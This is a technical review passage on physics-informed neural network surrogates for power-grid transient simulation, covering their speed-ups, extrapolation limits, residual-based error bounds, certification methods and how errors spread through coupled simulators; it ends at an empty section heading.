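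Each of these networks is trained for one grid and one kind of event at one location. Ventura Nadal, Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, put the best speed-up from such whole-grid networks at 10,000 times, but judged the approach unfeasible because training takes a lot of computation and the networks generalise poorly. The group now trains networks for single components and uses a conventional solver for the rest of the grid.

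### A wind turbine with one learned block

The November 2025 study by Ventura Nadal and colleagues applies this idea to electromagnetic transient simulation of a 100 MW wind plant, modelled as a single turbine that feeds an external grid through a filter. The PINN replaces only the phase-locked loop, which estimates the grid's angle. The loop rotates the measured voltages by its estimate, and if the estimate is right, one component of the result is zero. A controller uses any nonzero value to correct the frequency, which the loop integrates to get a new angle. The rotation uses the sine and cosine of the unknown angle, so a conventional program has to iterate at each step to solve the loop exactly.

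The network, with three layers of 64 units, predicts the loop's next state directly:

$$\hat y_t = y_{t-\Delta t} + \Delta t \cdot N(\Delta t,\; x_t,\; y_{t-\Delta t})$$

Here $x_t$ holds the present voltages, $y$ is the state of the loop, $\Delta t$ is the time step and $N$ is the network's output. Multiplying by $\Delta t$ makes the previous state a hard constraint. The inputs and outputs are the same as the original block's, so the rest of the program needs no change.

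Ventura Nadal and colleagues wrote their own solver and ran it with and without the network, both times in 100-microsecond steps. In the main four-second case, active power steps up to 0.65 per unit, then reactive power steps up to 0.25, and finally a short circuit lowers the grid's voltage by 20 percent for a tenth of a second. They also simulated 20 random events of similar kinds. The errors below are per-unit differences between the two versions of the solver.

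| | Main case | Average of 20 events |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 4.24 | 4.87 |
| Current, mean error | 0.000018 | 0.000009 |
| Current, largest error | 0.00051 | 0.00018 |
| Voltage, mean error | 0.0000023 | 0.00049 |
| Voltage, largest error | 0.00006 | 0.00069 |

These errors are tiny, and even the peak voltage error is below a tenth of a percent of normal voltage. But the mean voltage error over the 20 events is about 200 times that of the main case and nearly as large as the peak, which suggests a steady offset in some events. The study doesn't explain this. The loop's angle was off by 0.03 degrees on average and 0.06 at most. This error settled at a constant value instead of growing, probably because the loop keeps comparing its angle with the measured voltage.

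The researchers measured all of these errors against their own solver. They checked that solver against the commercial program PSCAD on a different run, in which active power ramps up over a second and reactive power changes three seconds later, and the curves overlapped. That run contained no short circuit and did not use the network, so the evidence for the network's response to a fault comes entirely from the researchers' own code. The turbine model is also fairly simple. It treats the converter as a smooth voltage source, assumes a constant internal DC voltage and leaves out the turbine's generator.

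The 4.24-fold speed-up depends on a slow baseline. Replacing one block made the whole simulation that much faster, so the block must have taken at least 76 percent of the original run time. It took so long because the baseline solver iterated to close the loop. Ventura Nadal and colleagues write that reusing the previous step's value is the fastest method and the most common in practice, but they did not time it. The network would probably gain less speed against that method, though it would be more accurate. The grid's angle advances 1.8 degrees in 100 microseconds, so using the old angle without compensating gives an error about 65 times the network's average.

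### Joining learned components into a grid

A generator's PINN needs the voltage at the generator's terminals throughout the time step. That voltage depends on the currents from all the other generators, which aren't available until the simulator has solved the step. Every method has to resolve this circular dependency through an interface variable, a quantity such as a voltage or current that a component model passes to the rest of the simulator.

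*PINNSim* (Stiasny, Chatzivasileiadis and Zhang, 2023) assumes that the voltage at every bus follows a simple curve, usually a quadratic, over each time step. From that curve, a PINN for each generator predicts the generator's angle and speed, which the program uses to calculate the current the generator injects. The admittance matrix gives the current that the lines would carry at the same voltages. The program adjusts the coefficients of the voltage curves and repeats the calculation until the currents balance at several moments within the step.

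They tested PINNSim on the 9-bus system, a textbook grid with three generators, by halving the mechanical power of one generator. Their yardstick was the trapezoidal rule, the usual method in commercial programs, which estimates the change over a step $h$ from the average of the rates $f$ at its two ends:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{h}{2}\,(f_n + f_{n+1})$$

With steps of 0.25 seconds the trapezoidal rule lost track of the swing, while PINNSim followed it closely. Stiasny and colleagues also timed both methods over 2.4 seconds and measured the largest frequency error at one generator against Assimulo at a very strict tolerance:

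| Method | Step | Number of steps | Run time | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoidal, 1 iteration per step | 0.04 s | 60 | 0.47 s | 0.013 Hz |
| Trapezoidal, 2 iterations per step | 0.04 s | 60 | 0.90 s | 0.012 Hz |
| PINNSim | 0.20 s | 12 | 0.78 s | 0.010 Hz |
| PINNSim | 0.24 s | 10 | 0.67 s | 0.015 Hz |

PINNSim needed a fifth as many steps, but each step took four to eight times as long, so it was hardly faster. Stiasny and colleagues point out that they had optimised neither program. A later European project, also called PINNSim, aims for a hundredfold speed-up, which would have to come from better code and from harder cases than this one. Stiasny and colleagues left short circuits and line trips, which make voltages jump, for future work.

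The plug-and-play method keeps the conventional solver and replaces the trapezoidal formula only for chosen generators. The network's inputs are the step length, the generator's state and the terminal voltage at both ends of the step, and the method assumes the voltage changes linearly between them. At each step, the solver uses Newton's method, which repeatedly corrects a guess until all the equations hold at once. The network becomes one of those equations, and automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives that Newton's method needs.

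Ventura Nadal and colleagues used a neural network to model the generator with the least inertia in the 9-bus system, because that generator moves fastest and limits the step length. After ten simulated seconds with 8-millisecond steps, the hybrid solver's errors against Assimulo were a fifth to a tenth of the purely trapezoidal solver's. But with very short steps the trapezoidal rule was more accurate, because its error vanishes as the step shrinks and the network's doesn't. With 40-millisecond steps, both solvers drifted from the true trajectory within two seconds, though the hybrid drifted more slowly.

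They then tested a 57-bus system with seven generators, using the same network for four of them. Over three seconds, with 20-millisecond steps, accuracy improved by 51 percent for those four generators and by 24 percent for the simulation as a whole. They report no run times and argue that better accuracy allows longer steps. The error of the trapezoidal rule grows roughly with the square of the step, so if the overall error fell by 24 percent, the step could be only about 15 percent longer at the original accuracy.

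In a related version, Ventura Nadal, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Power System Dynamics*, gave the neural network the generator's injected current instead of its terminal voltage. The same network worked in the 9-, 14- and 30-bus systems without retraining, which supports the claim that a component model can be reused across grids. They compared steps of 20 milliseconds with a reference run of the same solver at 1 millisecond. When the last load in each system doubled, the replaced generator's angle became 40 to 52 percent more accurate, but the other machines' angles improved by only 13 percent on the 9-bus system and 3 to 4 percent on the larger two.

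A third way to couple the parts is to alternate between two solvers. Li, Zhao and Yue (2023), in *Integrating Learning and Physics based Computation for Fast Online Transient Analysis*, trained a predictor for each generator and kept the ordinary power-flow calculation, which is already fast, for the voltages. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Power Flow for Scalable Online Transient Analysis*, use a PINN as the predictor. The PINNs update the generators, the power-flow solver updates the grid, and the two exchange results repeatedly. The PINNs are trained first on the equations alone and then also on simulated data. Gu and colleagues report very high accuracy on the 9-bus system. Alternating is simple to program, but plug-and-play solves everything at once because, Ventura Nadal and colleagues argue, this handles stiff equations better.

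### What a speed-up counts

A network that can compute a single moment directly has an advantage only if the engineer needs just that moment. *Solving the Elastic Wave Equation with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from outside power systems. A conventional solver took 20.5 seconds to compute a wave at 100 successive instants. The PINN took 1.91 seconds for the final instant alone, about eleven times faster, but 219 seconds for all 100, about eleven times slower. Stability studies often need the whole curve, for instance to check whether the frequency crosses a limit before settling at a safe value. A program can evaluate a small network at many instants in parallel, which narrows the gap.

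Training also costs time. Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis write the total cost of $n$ simulations as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{up-front}} + n\,C_{\text{run}}$$

where the up-front part covers training and data. The wave network trained for four and a half hours and saves 18.6 seconds each time someone wants a single instant, so it pays for itself after about 875 uses. On the 11-bus grid, a thousand training passes at 0.66 seconds take 11 minutes, and one conventional run takes about 0.08 seconds, judging by the time needed to create the data. The network would break even after roughly 8,700 runs. But its only inputs were the time and the size of the lost load. Simulating all 201 load losses in the test set would take about 15 seconds, and interpolating between them would probably serve as well as the network.

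Faster simulation makes up for training time much sooner in electromagnetic transient studies. Ventura Nadal and colleagues give the example of a two-hour simulation cut to 20 to 30 minutes. Their plug-and-play network needed about four hours of training on a powerful graphics processor. If the network for the phase-locked loop took as long to train, the time saved would exceed the training time by the third such simulation.

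Those savings last only as long as the parameters stay fixed. A network trained on a whole grid must be retrained when a line is out of service. The phase-locked loop's network is trained for fixed gains, so it must be retrained if an engineer adjusts them to stop a turbine oscillating on a weak grid. Making the gains inputs avoids retraining but gives the network more to learn. The 57-bus test used identical parameters for its four generators so that one network could represent them all, but generators in a real grid differ. Training networks for a hundred different generators, at four hours each, would take 400 hours.

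All these grids are small, standard test cases with at most 57 buses, whereas a real transmission grid can have thousands. The 9-bus and 11-bus systems come from textbooks, and the 14-, 30-, 39- and 57-bus systems are long-established benchmarks. The turbine study covers a single plant, so it doesn't test how hundreds of learned blocks interact.

### Inputs outside the training range

Training constrains a network's output only where there are data or collocation points. Suppose a network with one unit, trained on angles up to 60 degrees, approximates the power curve $\sin\delta$ as $1.28\tanh(0.78\,\delta)$, with $\delta$ in radians. This matches the sine to within 0.01 throughout that range, but at 120 degrees it gives 1.19 instead of 0.87. The real curve falls beyond 90 degrees but the learned one keeps rising, so a simulation that used it would show the rotor being pulled back and the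 grid remaining stable.

PINNSim's networks were trained on time steps of up to 0.3 seconds, and their errors stayed nearly constant up to that length, then grew. A solver can avoid the larger errors by taking shorter steps, but it can't control the voltages that a fault produces. The plug-and-play network was trained on terminal voltages between 0.97 and 1.03 per unit, and even a mild short circuit would push a nearby generator below that range. The turbine's network covers voltages up to 1.1 times normal, which an overvoltage after a fault could exceed.

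Ventura Nadal and colleagues call it essential to check whether each query lies inside the range the network was trained on. A simulator can store the lowest and highest training value of every input and compare each query against them, which takes almost no computation. Since the network has the same inputs and outputs as the block it replaces, the simulator could switch to the conventional method for any step that fails the check. It would also have to check the trial values within each Newton iteration, because a wildly inaccurate output there can keep the iteration from converging.

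Such a check can still miss gaps inside the range. Each generator in PINNSim has nine inputs and 2,500 simulated training points. On a regular grid, that many points would allow fewer than three values per input, so a query can be within every limit and still be far from any simulated point. The collocation points help fill these gaps. Stiasny and colleagues also chose their ranges to cover every condition that arose in the test simulation, which an engineer can't do for a fault that nobody has simulated yet.

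The check can't detect a change in a parameter that isn't an input to the network. If someone retunes the phase-locked loop, the voltages may look normal while the network keeps predicting behaviour under the old settings. Before the run begins, the simulator therefore has to compare the case's parameters with those used in training.

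## Does a small equation error mean a small prediction error?

Comparing a network with a trusted simulator measures the network's prediction error only for events that someone has simulated, but a program can compute the residual (the equation error) for any event. A small residual guarantees an accurate prediction over a short time. This guarantee weakens exponentially as the prediction extends further ahead, and it can be useless within two seconds for a generator close to losing step.

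### Residual and solution error

Let $x$ be the list of a device's states, such as a rotor's angle and speed, and let the equations be $dx/dt = f(x)$. If the network predicts $\hat x(t)$, the residual and the solution error are

$$R(t) = \frac{d\hat x}{dt} - f(\hat x(t)), \qquad e(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t)$$

Everything in the residual $R$ is known, but the solution error $e$ depends on the true trajectory $x(t)$, which can only be found by solving the equations. Training reduces $R$, but an engineer who wants to know whether a rotor will pass 90 degrees needs to know how large $e$ is.

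Residuals of the same size can produce very different errors. For example, an undamped machine with unit inertia and a stiffness of 4 swings at 2 radians per second. Suppose the residual of its swing equation peaks at 0.01. If the residual is a fast ripple, $0.01\cos(20t)$, the angle error is at most about 0.00005 radians. If it is constant, the error can reach 0.005. If it oscillates at the machine's own frequency, it pushes in time with the swing, and the error grows to about 0.05 after 20 seconds. That is a thousand times the error from the ripple, although the average squared residual is the same. *A posteriori analysis of neural network approximations of partial differential equations* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which the quantity that training minimises can go to zero while the distance to the true solution stops shrinking.

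### How fast an error can grow

A bound on the solution error requires two numbers. One is $r$, a ceiling on the size of the residual at every instant. The other is $m$, the fastest rate at which the equations themselves can drive two nearby states apart. Formally, $m$ satisfies

$$(f(u) - f(v))\cdot(u - v) \le m\,|u-v|^2$$

for all states $u$ and $v$ in the region of interest. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive the bound from these two numbers in a few lines. Subtracting the network's equation from the true one gives

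$$\frac{de}{dt} = f(x) - f(\hat x) - R$$

The difference $f(x) - f(\hat x)$ can lengthen the error by at most $m|e|$ per second, and the residual can add at most $r$ per second, so

$$\frac{d|e|}{dt} \le m|e| + r$$

Multiplying by $e^{-mt}$ turns this into

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-mt}|e|\right) \le r\,e^{-mt}$$

If the network starts from the right state, as a hard constraint ensures, integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

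$$|e(T)| \le r\,\frac{e^{mT}-1}{m}$$

A network that starts with an error $e_0$ adds $e^{mT}|e_0|$ to the right-hand side.

Suppose that $r = 0.01$ and $m = 5$ per second. The bound is 0.0034 after 0.2 seconds, 0.29 after one second and 44 after two. If the states are angles in radians, 44 is seven full turns of the rotor, so by then the bound is too loose to be useful. Once $mT$ is large, training the network until the residual is ten times smaller delays the time at which the bound reaches a given value by only $\ln(10)/5$, or 0.46 seconds.

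Because the error bound grows exponentially with time, it is smaller for networks that predict a short step, but chaining short steps doesn't avoid the growth. Ten steps of 0.2 seconds, each starting from the previous prediction, have the same bound of 44 after two seconds, because every step multiplies the error it inherits by 2.7. For systems with fast error growth, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, suggest observation points, where a new observation restarts the error accumulation. This could work for a network that tracks a running grid, but not for a study of a fault that hasn't happened, because there are no measurements to restart from.

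A conventional solver's errors can grow by the same factor, but the solver can shorten its steps until each one adds almost no error. As in the plug-and-play tests, a network's error doesn't shrink to zero as the step does. In *Error estimation for physics-informed neural networks with implicit Runge-Kutta methods*, Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis (2024) trained a network on the logistic equation, a simple model of growth that levels off, and found a much larger error for a step of 5 time units than for a step of 10. They also point out that PINNs compete with conventional methods only at large steps, where the bound is weakest.

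### The edge of stability

The growth rate depends on where the generator is in its swing. For the generator on the weakened line, which balances at $\delta^* = 39.5$ degrees, small swings have a frequency $\Omega$ of 6.17 radians per second, or about 1 Hz. Let the size of an error combine the angle error in radians with the speed error divided by $\Omega$. Without damping, the growth rate at an angle $\delta$ is then

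$$m(\delta) = \frac{\Omega}{2}\left|1 - \frac{\cos\delta}{\cos\delta^*}\right|$$

At the balance point this is zero. A small error there swings back and forth without growing, and the bound reduces to $rT$, or 0.02 after two seconds with $r = 0.01$. Further out, the bound has to use the largest $m$ in a region that contains both the true and the predicted trajectory:

| Region of rotor angles | Largest $m$ (per second) | Bound after 0.2 s | Bound after 2 s |
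|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 70° | 1.7 | 0.0024 | 0.17 |
| 0° to 90° | 3.1 | 0.0028 | 1.5 |
| 0° to 140.5° | 6.2 | 0.0039 | 371 |

The swing that peaked at 63 degrees fits in the first region, where the error bound of 0.17 radians, about 10 degrees, might be good enough for a first screening. The last region extends to the unstable balance point. Errors do grow at 6.2 per second there because, when two rotors start on either side of that point, one swings back and the other runs away. No analysis can remove this growth. But the bound applies the worst rate for the full two seconds, even if the rotor is near the unstable point for only a fraction of that time, so it overestimates the error most in the cases that decide whether the grid is stable. Letting $m$ vary with time, which Huseynov and colleagues allow, would tighten the bound.

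The choice of $m$ matters a great deal for systems that oscillate. Hillebrecht and Unger used the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the difference between two states' rates of change to the distance between the states. This constant also includes the motion of two states that circle a balance point without separating. For the generator it is 6.17 even at the balance point, so their bound would be 371 after two seconds for a swing whose error hardly grows. Huseynov and colleagues show the same effect on an unstable oscillating system with $m = 0.35$ and a Lipschitz constant of 20. The network's true error at the end was 0.00057. The bound from Huseynov and colleagues was 0.023, about 40 times the true error but still informative, while the Lipschitz bound was 57 million.

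If damping makes $m$ negative, errors decay and the bound levels off at $r/|m|$. This seems promising for stiff inverter models, in which fast motions decay quickly. On a stiff test system with 96 states and $m = -1$, the final bound was 0.000065. The true error was more than 5,000 times smaller, but the bound would still be low enough for most users.

### Certifying the growth rate and the residual

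A bound is reliable only if its $m$ and $r$ are. For a single generator, the formula above gives $m$ for any range of angles. For larger models, Hillebrecht and Unger estimated their growth constant by differentiating the equations at the collocation points and taking the largest value. They warn that using too few points may underestimate the constant, which would invalidate the bound. They tested the method on a simple decay equation and on an inverted pendulum on a moving cart, whose equation has a sine term and damping, like the swing equation. They divided four seconds into 50 intervals and examined the error within each. The error estimate stayed above the actual error throughout. Most of the estimate came from small errors in the network's starting states, which a hard constraint would have corrected.

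A companion paper, also called *Certified machine learning* (2022), extended the bound to partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in space as well as time. In *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023) derived bounds for most linear ordinary differential equations and some nonlinear ones, and found that the tighter bounds took longer to compute.

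The residual is harder to certify, because a program can evaluate it only at separate points. A limit on its slope also bounds it between those points. Suppose samples taken 0.01 seconds apart never exceed 0.008, and the residual changes by at most 0.4 per second. No point is more than 0.005 seconds from a sample, so the residual can rise by at most 0.002 between samples, and $r = 0.01$ is safe. Estimating the slope limit from the same samples would not be rigorous, because the slope could be larger between them. Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in numerics*, therefore compute rigorous limits on the network's derivatives from its weights. They tested this on the heat and wave equations. For the heat equation in three dimensions, they started with 500 million cells and then divided some of them further. They describe the resulting error bounds as true but often pessimistic.

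Another approach bounds the residual by passing whole ranges of inputs through the network. Suppose the residual is $t - t^2$ for $t$ between 0 and 1, which has a maximum of 0.25. Both $t$ and $t^2$ lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic places their difference between −1 and 1. Dividing the range of $t$ into ten equal pieces and treating each separately lowers the upper bound to 0.35, and using a hundred pieces lowers it to 0.26.

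Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, do this with straight-line bounds instead of plain intervals. Their program, ∂-CROWN, belongs to the same family as the software that verifies dispatch proxies, but it also bounds the network's derivatives, which the residual contains. It repeatedly splits the part of the domain where the bound is loosest. They applied it to networks for four partial differential equations:

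| Equation | Largest squared residual, 10,000 samples | Largest squared residual, 1,000,000 samples | Proved ceiling | Time to prove | Mean solution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 3 days | 0.0006 |
| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days | 0.0017 |
| Allen-Cahn (alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days | 0.0079 |
| Diffusion-sorption (groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days | 0.099 |

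For the groundwater equation, the maximum squared residual was almost 20,000 times higher in the larger sample than in the smaller one. An engineer who stopped at 10,000 points would have put a far too low $r$ into the bound. A high maximum residual doesn't prove that a network predicts poorly, since the Allen-Cahn network has one and still predicts the solution well on average. Eiras and colleagues state that they have no formal guarantee on the solution error. To get one, they would also need a growth rate for each equation.

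The times in the table come from a laptop, and all four networks had only two inputs, time and one space coordinate. Halving the range of both inputs gives four pieces. PINNSim uses nine inputs for each generator, and halving all nine ranges gives 512 pieces. A certificate for a generator may therefore need a much better splitting method.

### Learn and Verify

*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) avoids using the growth rate by bounding the true solution between two curves. For an equation $du/dt = f(t,u)$ with one unknown, the upper curve must start at or above the true starting value, and its slope must be at least $f(t,u)$ at every point on the curve. The lower curve must start at or below the true starting value, and its slope must be at most $f(t,u)$ at every point on the curve. A solution must then exist between them, because a trajectory that reached the upper curve would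 have a slope no greater than the curve's and couldn't cross it. For example, $1.1e^{-0.9t}$ and $0.9e^{-1.1t}$ enclose the solution of $du/dt = -u$ that starts at 1.

The method trains an ordinary PINN, then two more networks whose outputs lie between zero and a chosen tolerance. Subtracting one output from the PINN's prediction gives the lower curve, and adding the other gives the upper curve. Their loss penalises the worst violation of the two slope conditions, smoothed to encourage a small safety margin. Training can't guarantee the conditions between sample points, so a separate program checks them over the whole time range with interval arithmetic. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up to cover the computer's rounding errors, and it halves any interval where the check is inconclusive.

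Tanaka and Yatabe tested the method on three equations with a single unknown, each from one starting value. On the logistic equation, whose solution rises from 0.5 towards 2, at least 98 percent of the runs passed at a tolerance of 0.016, between 13 and 25 percent passed at 0.008, depending on the number of layers, and none passed at 0.004. The sharp drop gives a rough measure of the original PINN's error. They needed more training to reach similar success rates on a version with coefficients that change over time. For the Riccati equation, they proved that the solution becomes infinite at a time between 1.9375 and 2.005.

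A generator has at least two coupled states, angle and speed, so the crossing argument doesn't apply directly. The conditions on the angle's curves would have to hold for every speed between the speed's curves, and vice versa. For the generator on the weakened line, each band then widens at a rate proportional to the other's width. Both widths grow exponentially at 6.17 per second, even at the balance point, where true errors don't grow. Tilted or rotating regions might avoid this. Tanaka and Yatabe leave a larger class of equations for future work.

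### An error estimate on a generator model

No one seems to have tried any of these guaranteed bounds on a power-system model yet. The closest work, a 2024 paper by Stiasny and Chatzivasileiadis, estimates the error of a PINN for a generator with four states (two internal voltages, the rotor angle and the speed).

Their method uses an implicit Runge-Kutta scheme, whose stages link the states at several instants within a step. If $\hat k_i$ is the network's prediction at instant $i$, $x_0$ is the starting state and $h$ is the step length, the mismatch is

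$$\zeta_i = \hat k_i - x_0 - h\sum_j a_{ij}\,f(\hat k_j)$$

where the $a_{ij}$ are fixed weights. Accurate predictions leave almost no mismatch. To convert the mismatch into an error, the program solves a set of linear equations containing the derivatives of $f$, which describe how an error at one instant affects the others. This requires no simulation and no growth rate.

With eight instants per step, the estimates agreed closely with the errors measured against a very accurate solver, except in a few places where they were too high. An engineer can check the estimates without a solver, because those made with different step lengths should match at the same instant. But the calculation drops terms that grow with the square of the error, so it may fail when the network is badly wrong. The network's only inputs were the step length and the starting state, so the test didn't cover changes in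 the voltage at the generator's terminals.

### Why not just run the solver?

Certifying a neural network's predictions can take more computation than the simulation the network is meant to replace. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) acknowledges that neural networks have yet to show a practical benefit over classical methods for dynamical systems. The 87-fold speed-up that Misyris and colleagues reported doesn't account for the time certification takes.

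Certifying the groundwater network took 28 days of computing, about as long as 40,000 conventional solutions at the 59.83 seconds per point that Eiras and colleagues report, and the certificate showed that the network had a large residual. The network covers only one set of starting and boundary conditions, so an engineer could instead store a single conventional solution and interpolate. Learn and Verify takes much less time, with a few seconds of checking after up to 20 minutes of training, but it also certifies only one trajectory at a time. A conventional program solves an equation with one unknown almost instantly, and verified solvers that produce guaranteed bounds for ordinary differential equations have existed for years.

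Certification is worth the computing time when the certificate covers a whole range of inputs and the certified network replaces a slow computation many times. If certifying a component takes three days, as it did for Burgers' equation, recovering that time on the 11-bus test grid would take more than three million runs, because a conventional run takes only about 0.08 seconds. In an electromagnetic transient study that a learned component shortens from two hours to 30 minutes, about 50 runs would be enough.

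The phase-locked loop in the wind turbine model is probably the best candidate for a certified bound on prediction error. A four-second simulation uses its network 40,000 times, and each step lasts only 100 microseconds. Even if errors in the loop grew exponentially at a rate of 1,000 per second, that growth would raise the error bound for one step by only about 5 percent. Bounding the error over the whole simulation is harder, because errors carry over from each step to the next and the rest of the simulator reacts to them. If an engineer retunes the loop, neither the network nor the certificate remains valid.

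For stability studies, engineers could run the network on every fault and use the solver only where the error estimate is too large to tell whether the grid stays stable. Suppose a study has 10,000 faults, and each takes the solver one second and the network 0.01 seconds. If one fault in ten needs the solver, the study takes about 1,100 seconds instead of 10,000. On a heavily loaded grid, many more faults bring the system close to its stability limit, and if half of all faults need the solver, the study takes about 5,100 seconds.

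## Is a network that is accurate alone also accurate inside a grid simulator?

A neural network that predicts one generator accurately can still make a simulation of the whole grid inaccurate. Inside a simulator, the network's output shifts the voltages across the grid, including the voltage that the network receives as its next input. Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, studied this effect with physics-informed neural networks of synchronous generators. They derived a limit on how much error a component model can have if the simulation is to stay within a chosen tolerance. The limit is stricter on a weak grid than on a strong one.

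### Interface variables

An interface variable is a quantity, such as a current, that a component model passes to the rest of the simulator. If one model returns the wrong current for the voltage it receives, the simulator still finds voltages at which the currents balance, but those voltages are wrong, and every other device responds to them.

Suppose a surrogate's current is off by 0.02 per unit when its voltage is exactly right. Across a grid reactance of 0.3, this moves the voltage by 0.006. If the device changes its current by 1 per unit for each per unit of voltage, in the direction that adds to the error, the current error grows by 0.006, which moves the voltage by another 0.0018, and so on. The voltage error settles at 0.006/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.009. With a reactance of 0.6, it settles at 0.012/(1 − 0.6), or 0.03, so doubling the reactance makes the error about three and a half times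 as large. A device that reacted in the opposite direction would reduce the error instead.

A stand-alone test leaves out this loop because it gives the network the correct voltage at every step. Some tests described as closed-loop also leave out most of it. In *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting*, Wang, Le and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter surrogate that feeds its own predicted currents back as inputs, so its errors can accumulate from step to step. But they developed it on an inverter connected to a fixed voltage through a reactance of only about 0.002 per unit on the inverter's own rating, so a current error of 0.02 per unit would move the voltage by 0.00004 per unit. They describe this as a strong-grid condition and also report results for a simulated 9-bus system.

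A surrogate must match the grid before any disturbance begins. Bossart, Lara and colleagues (2024), in *Acceleration of Power System Dynamic Simulations using a Deep Equilibrium Layer*, require that at the start of a simulation the surrogate's states are at rest and its current equals the value from the power-flow calculation. If the states are not at rest, the whole grid has no steady state to start from. If the current is wrong, the other devices make up the difference, and the engineer studies a fault on a slightly different grid from the one intended. Their surrogate enforces both requirements as a hard constraint by solving for a starting state that satisfies them. Even an untrained network therefore starts correctly, although its response to a disturbance is meaningless.

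They also rotate the voltage into the device's own frame of reference before the network receives it, and rotate the resulting current back. Without this step, the prediction would depend on which node's angle the simulator set to zero.

### How much error a simulation can tolerate

Ellinas and colleagues' bound relates the allowed error in a component's output to the strength of the coupling, the growth of errors over time and the length of the simulation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the interface variables at any instant, $\delta x$ the resulting error in the simulator's states, and $\delta y$ the resulting error in its algebraic variables, such as the voltages. The network equations limit the error in the voltages:

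$$|\delta y| \le K_{yx}\,|\delta x| + K_{yz}\,\varepsilon$$

$K_{yz}$ measures how far the voltages move for each unit of interface error. If the interface variable is a current and no other device reacts, $K_{yz}$ is roughly the grid's reactance. $K_{yx}$ measures how far the voltages move in response to errors in the states, such as a rotor angle.

The voltage errors then act on the states:

$$\frac{d|\delta x|}{dt} \le \mu\,|\delta x| + L_y\,|\delta y|$$

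Here $\mu$ is the rate at which errors in the states would grow if the voltages were exact, and $L_y$ is the effect of a voltage error on the states' rates of change. Combining the two inequalities gives a growth rate of $\alpha = \mu + L_y K_{yx}$. If $\mu$ is slightly negative, a device's errors would die out in isolation but can grow once it is connected to the grid.

The growth argument used for the residual then limits the state error after a time $T$. If the errors in the states and voltages together must not exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, it is enough that

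$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}}{K_{yz}\left[1 + (1+K_{yx})\,L_y\,\dfrac{e^{\alpha T}-1}{\alpha}\right]}$$

Take $K_{yx} = 0.5$, $L_y = 1$, a growth rate $\alpha$ of 1 per second, a simulation of one second and a tolerance of 0.02. The fraction with the exponential is 1.72, so the bracket is $1 + 1.5 \times 1.72 = 3.58$. With $K_{yz} = 0.3$, the allowed interface error is $0.02/(0.3 \times 3.58)$, or about 0.019. With $K_{yz} = 0.6$ it is half that. The length of the simulation matters even more:

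| Simulated time | Allowed error, $K_{yz} = 0.3$ | Allowed error, $K_{yz} = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 1 s | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 2 s | 0.0063 | 0.0031 |
| 5 s | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |

No single accuracy threshold is therefore enough to approve a surrogate for every grid. A network approved on the intact grid may be too inaccurate for studying a line trip, because the trip raises the reactance and so lowers the allowed error. For a fault study, the network has to meet the error limit for the weakest grid that any simulated fault produces.

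The bound is a sufficient condition, so a surrogate that violates it may still give an accurate simulation. Its exponential term is based on errors growing at the worst rate throughout, and a five-second simulation would require an accuracy that few networks would reach. The constants are also hard to estimate, and Ellinas and colleagues leave tighter estimates to future work.

The trend was tested on the single-machine infinite-bus system, once with a strong grid and once with a weak one. The interface error was about 0.02 in both cases. The simulation deviated from the correct one by 0.00775 on the strong grid and by 0.01801 on the weak grid, 2.3 times as much. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same component model would pass on the strong grid and fail on the weak one.

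Ellinas and colleagues added an artificial error to the component's output instead of using a neural network, which let them keep the error the same size on both grids. The result supports the link between grid strength and error, but it doesn't show how a trained network's errors behave. Those errors change with the state of the machine, and a wrong voltage may move the network's inputs into a region where it is less accurate.

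### Accuracy alone and survival in a simulator

The best controlled comparison of a network's accuracy alone and inside a simulator comes from astrophysics. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) simulated the collapse of a star and replaced one block of the calculation, the exchange of energy between neutrinos and matter, with a neural network. Like a grid component, this block takes in a local state and affects the rest of the simulation only through the updated state it returns.

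Thümmler and Kuroda trained fourteen networks, measured each one's error on the same held-out data, and counted how many steps the simulation ran before it crashed. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between error and number of steps was +0.73, so the simulation tended to run longer with less accurate networks, but this came from differences between families of networks. When they controlled for family, the correlation was −0.04, so stand-alone error was not useful for predicting how long the simulation would run. The number of steps also varied with the random starting weights, so they retrained each network they compared at least five times.

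A simulation that doesn't crash can still be wrong. In one 6,000-step run, a gate returned uncertain cells to the exact solver, but the density still ended 19.9 percent too low. The error grew linearly, by about 0.003 percent per step, which is far too small to notice in a stand-alone test. If errors of this size had been random in sign, they would have mostly cancelled and left a deviation of about 0.3 percent.

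Unlike a collapsing star, a power grid has controls that may correct some errors. For example, the angle error of the phase-locked loop in the wind turbine study stopped growing. But *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026) lists similar risks for power systems, including false oscillations, drift and instability over long runs when unconstrained neural models operate inside an electromagnetic transient simulation. A researcher can check for a steady bias by averaging the signed errors in each interface variable, because the usual average of squared errors discards their sign.

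### Searching for the worst trajectory

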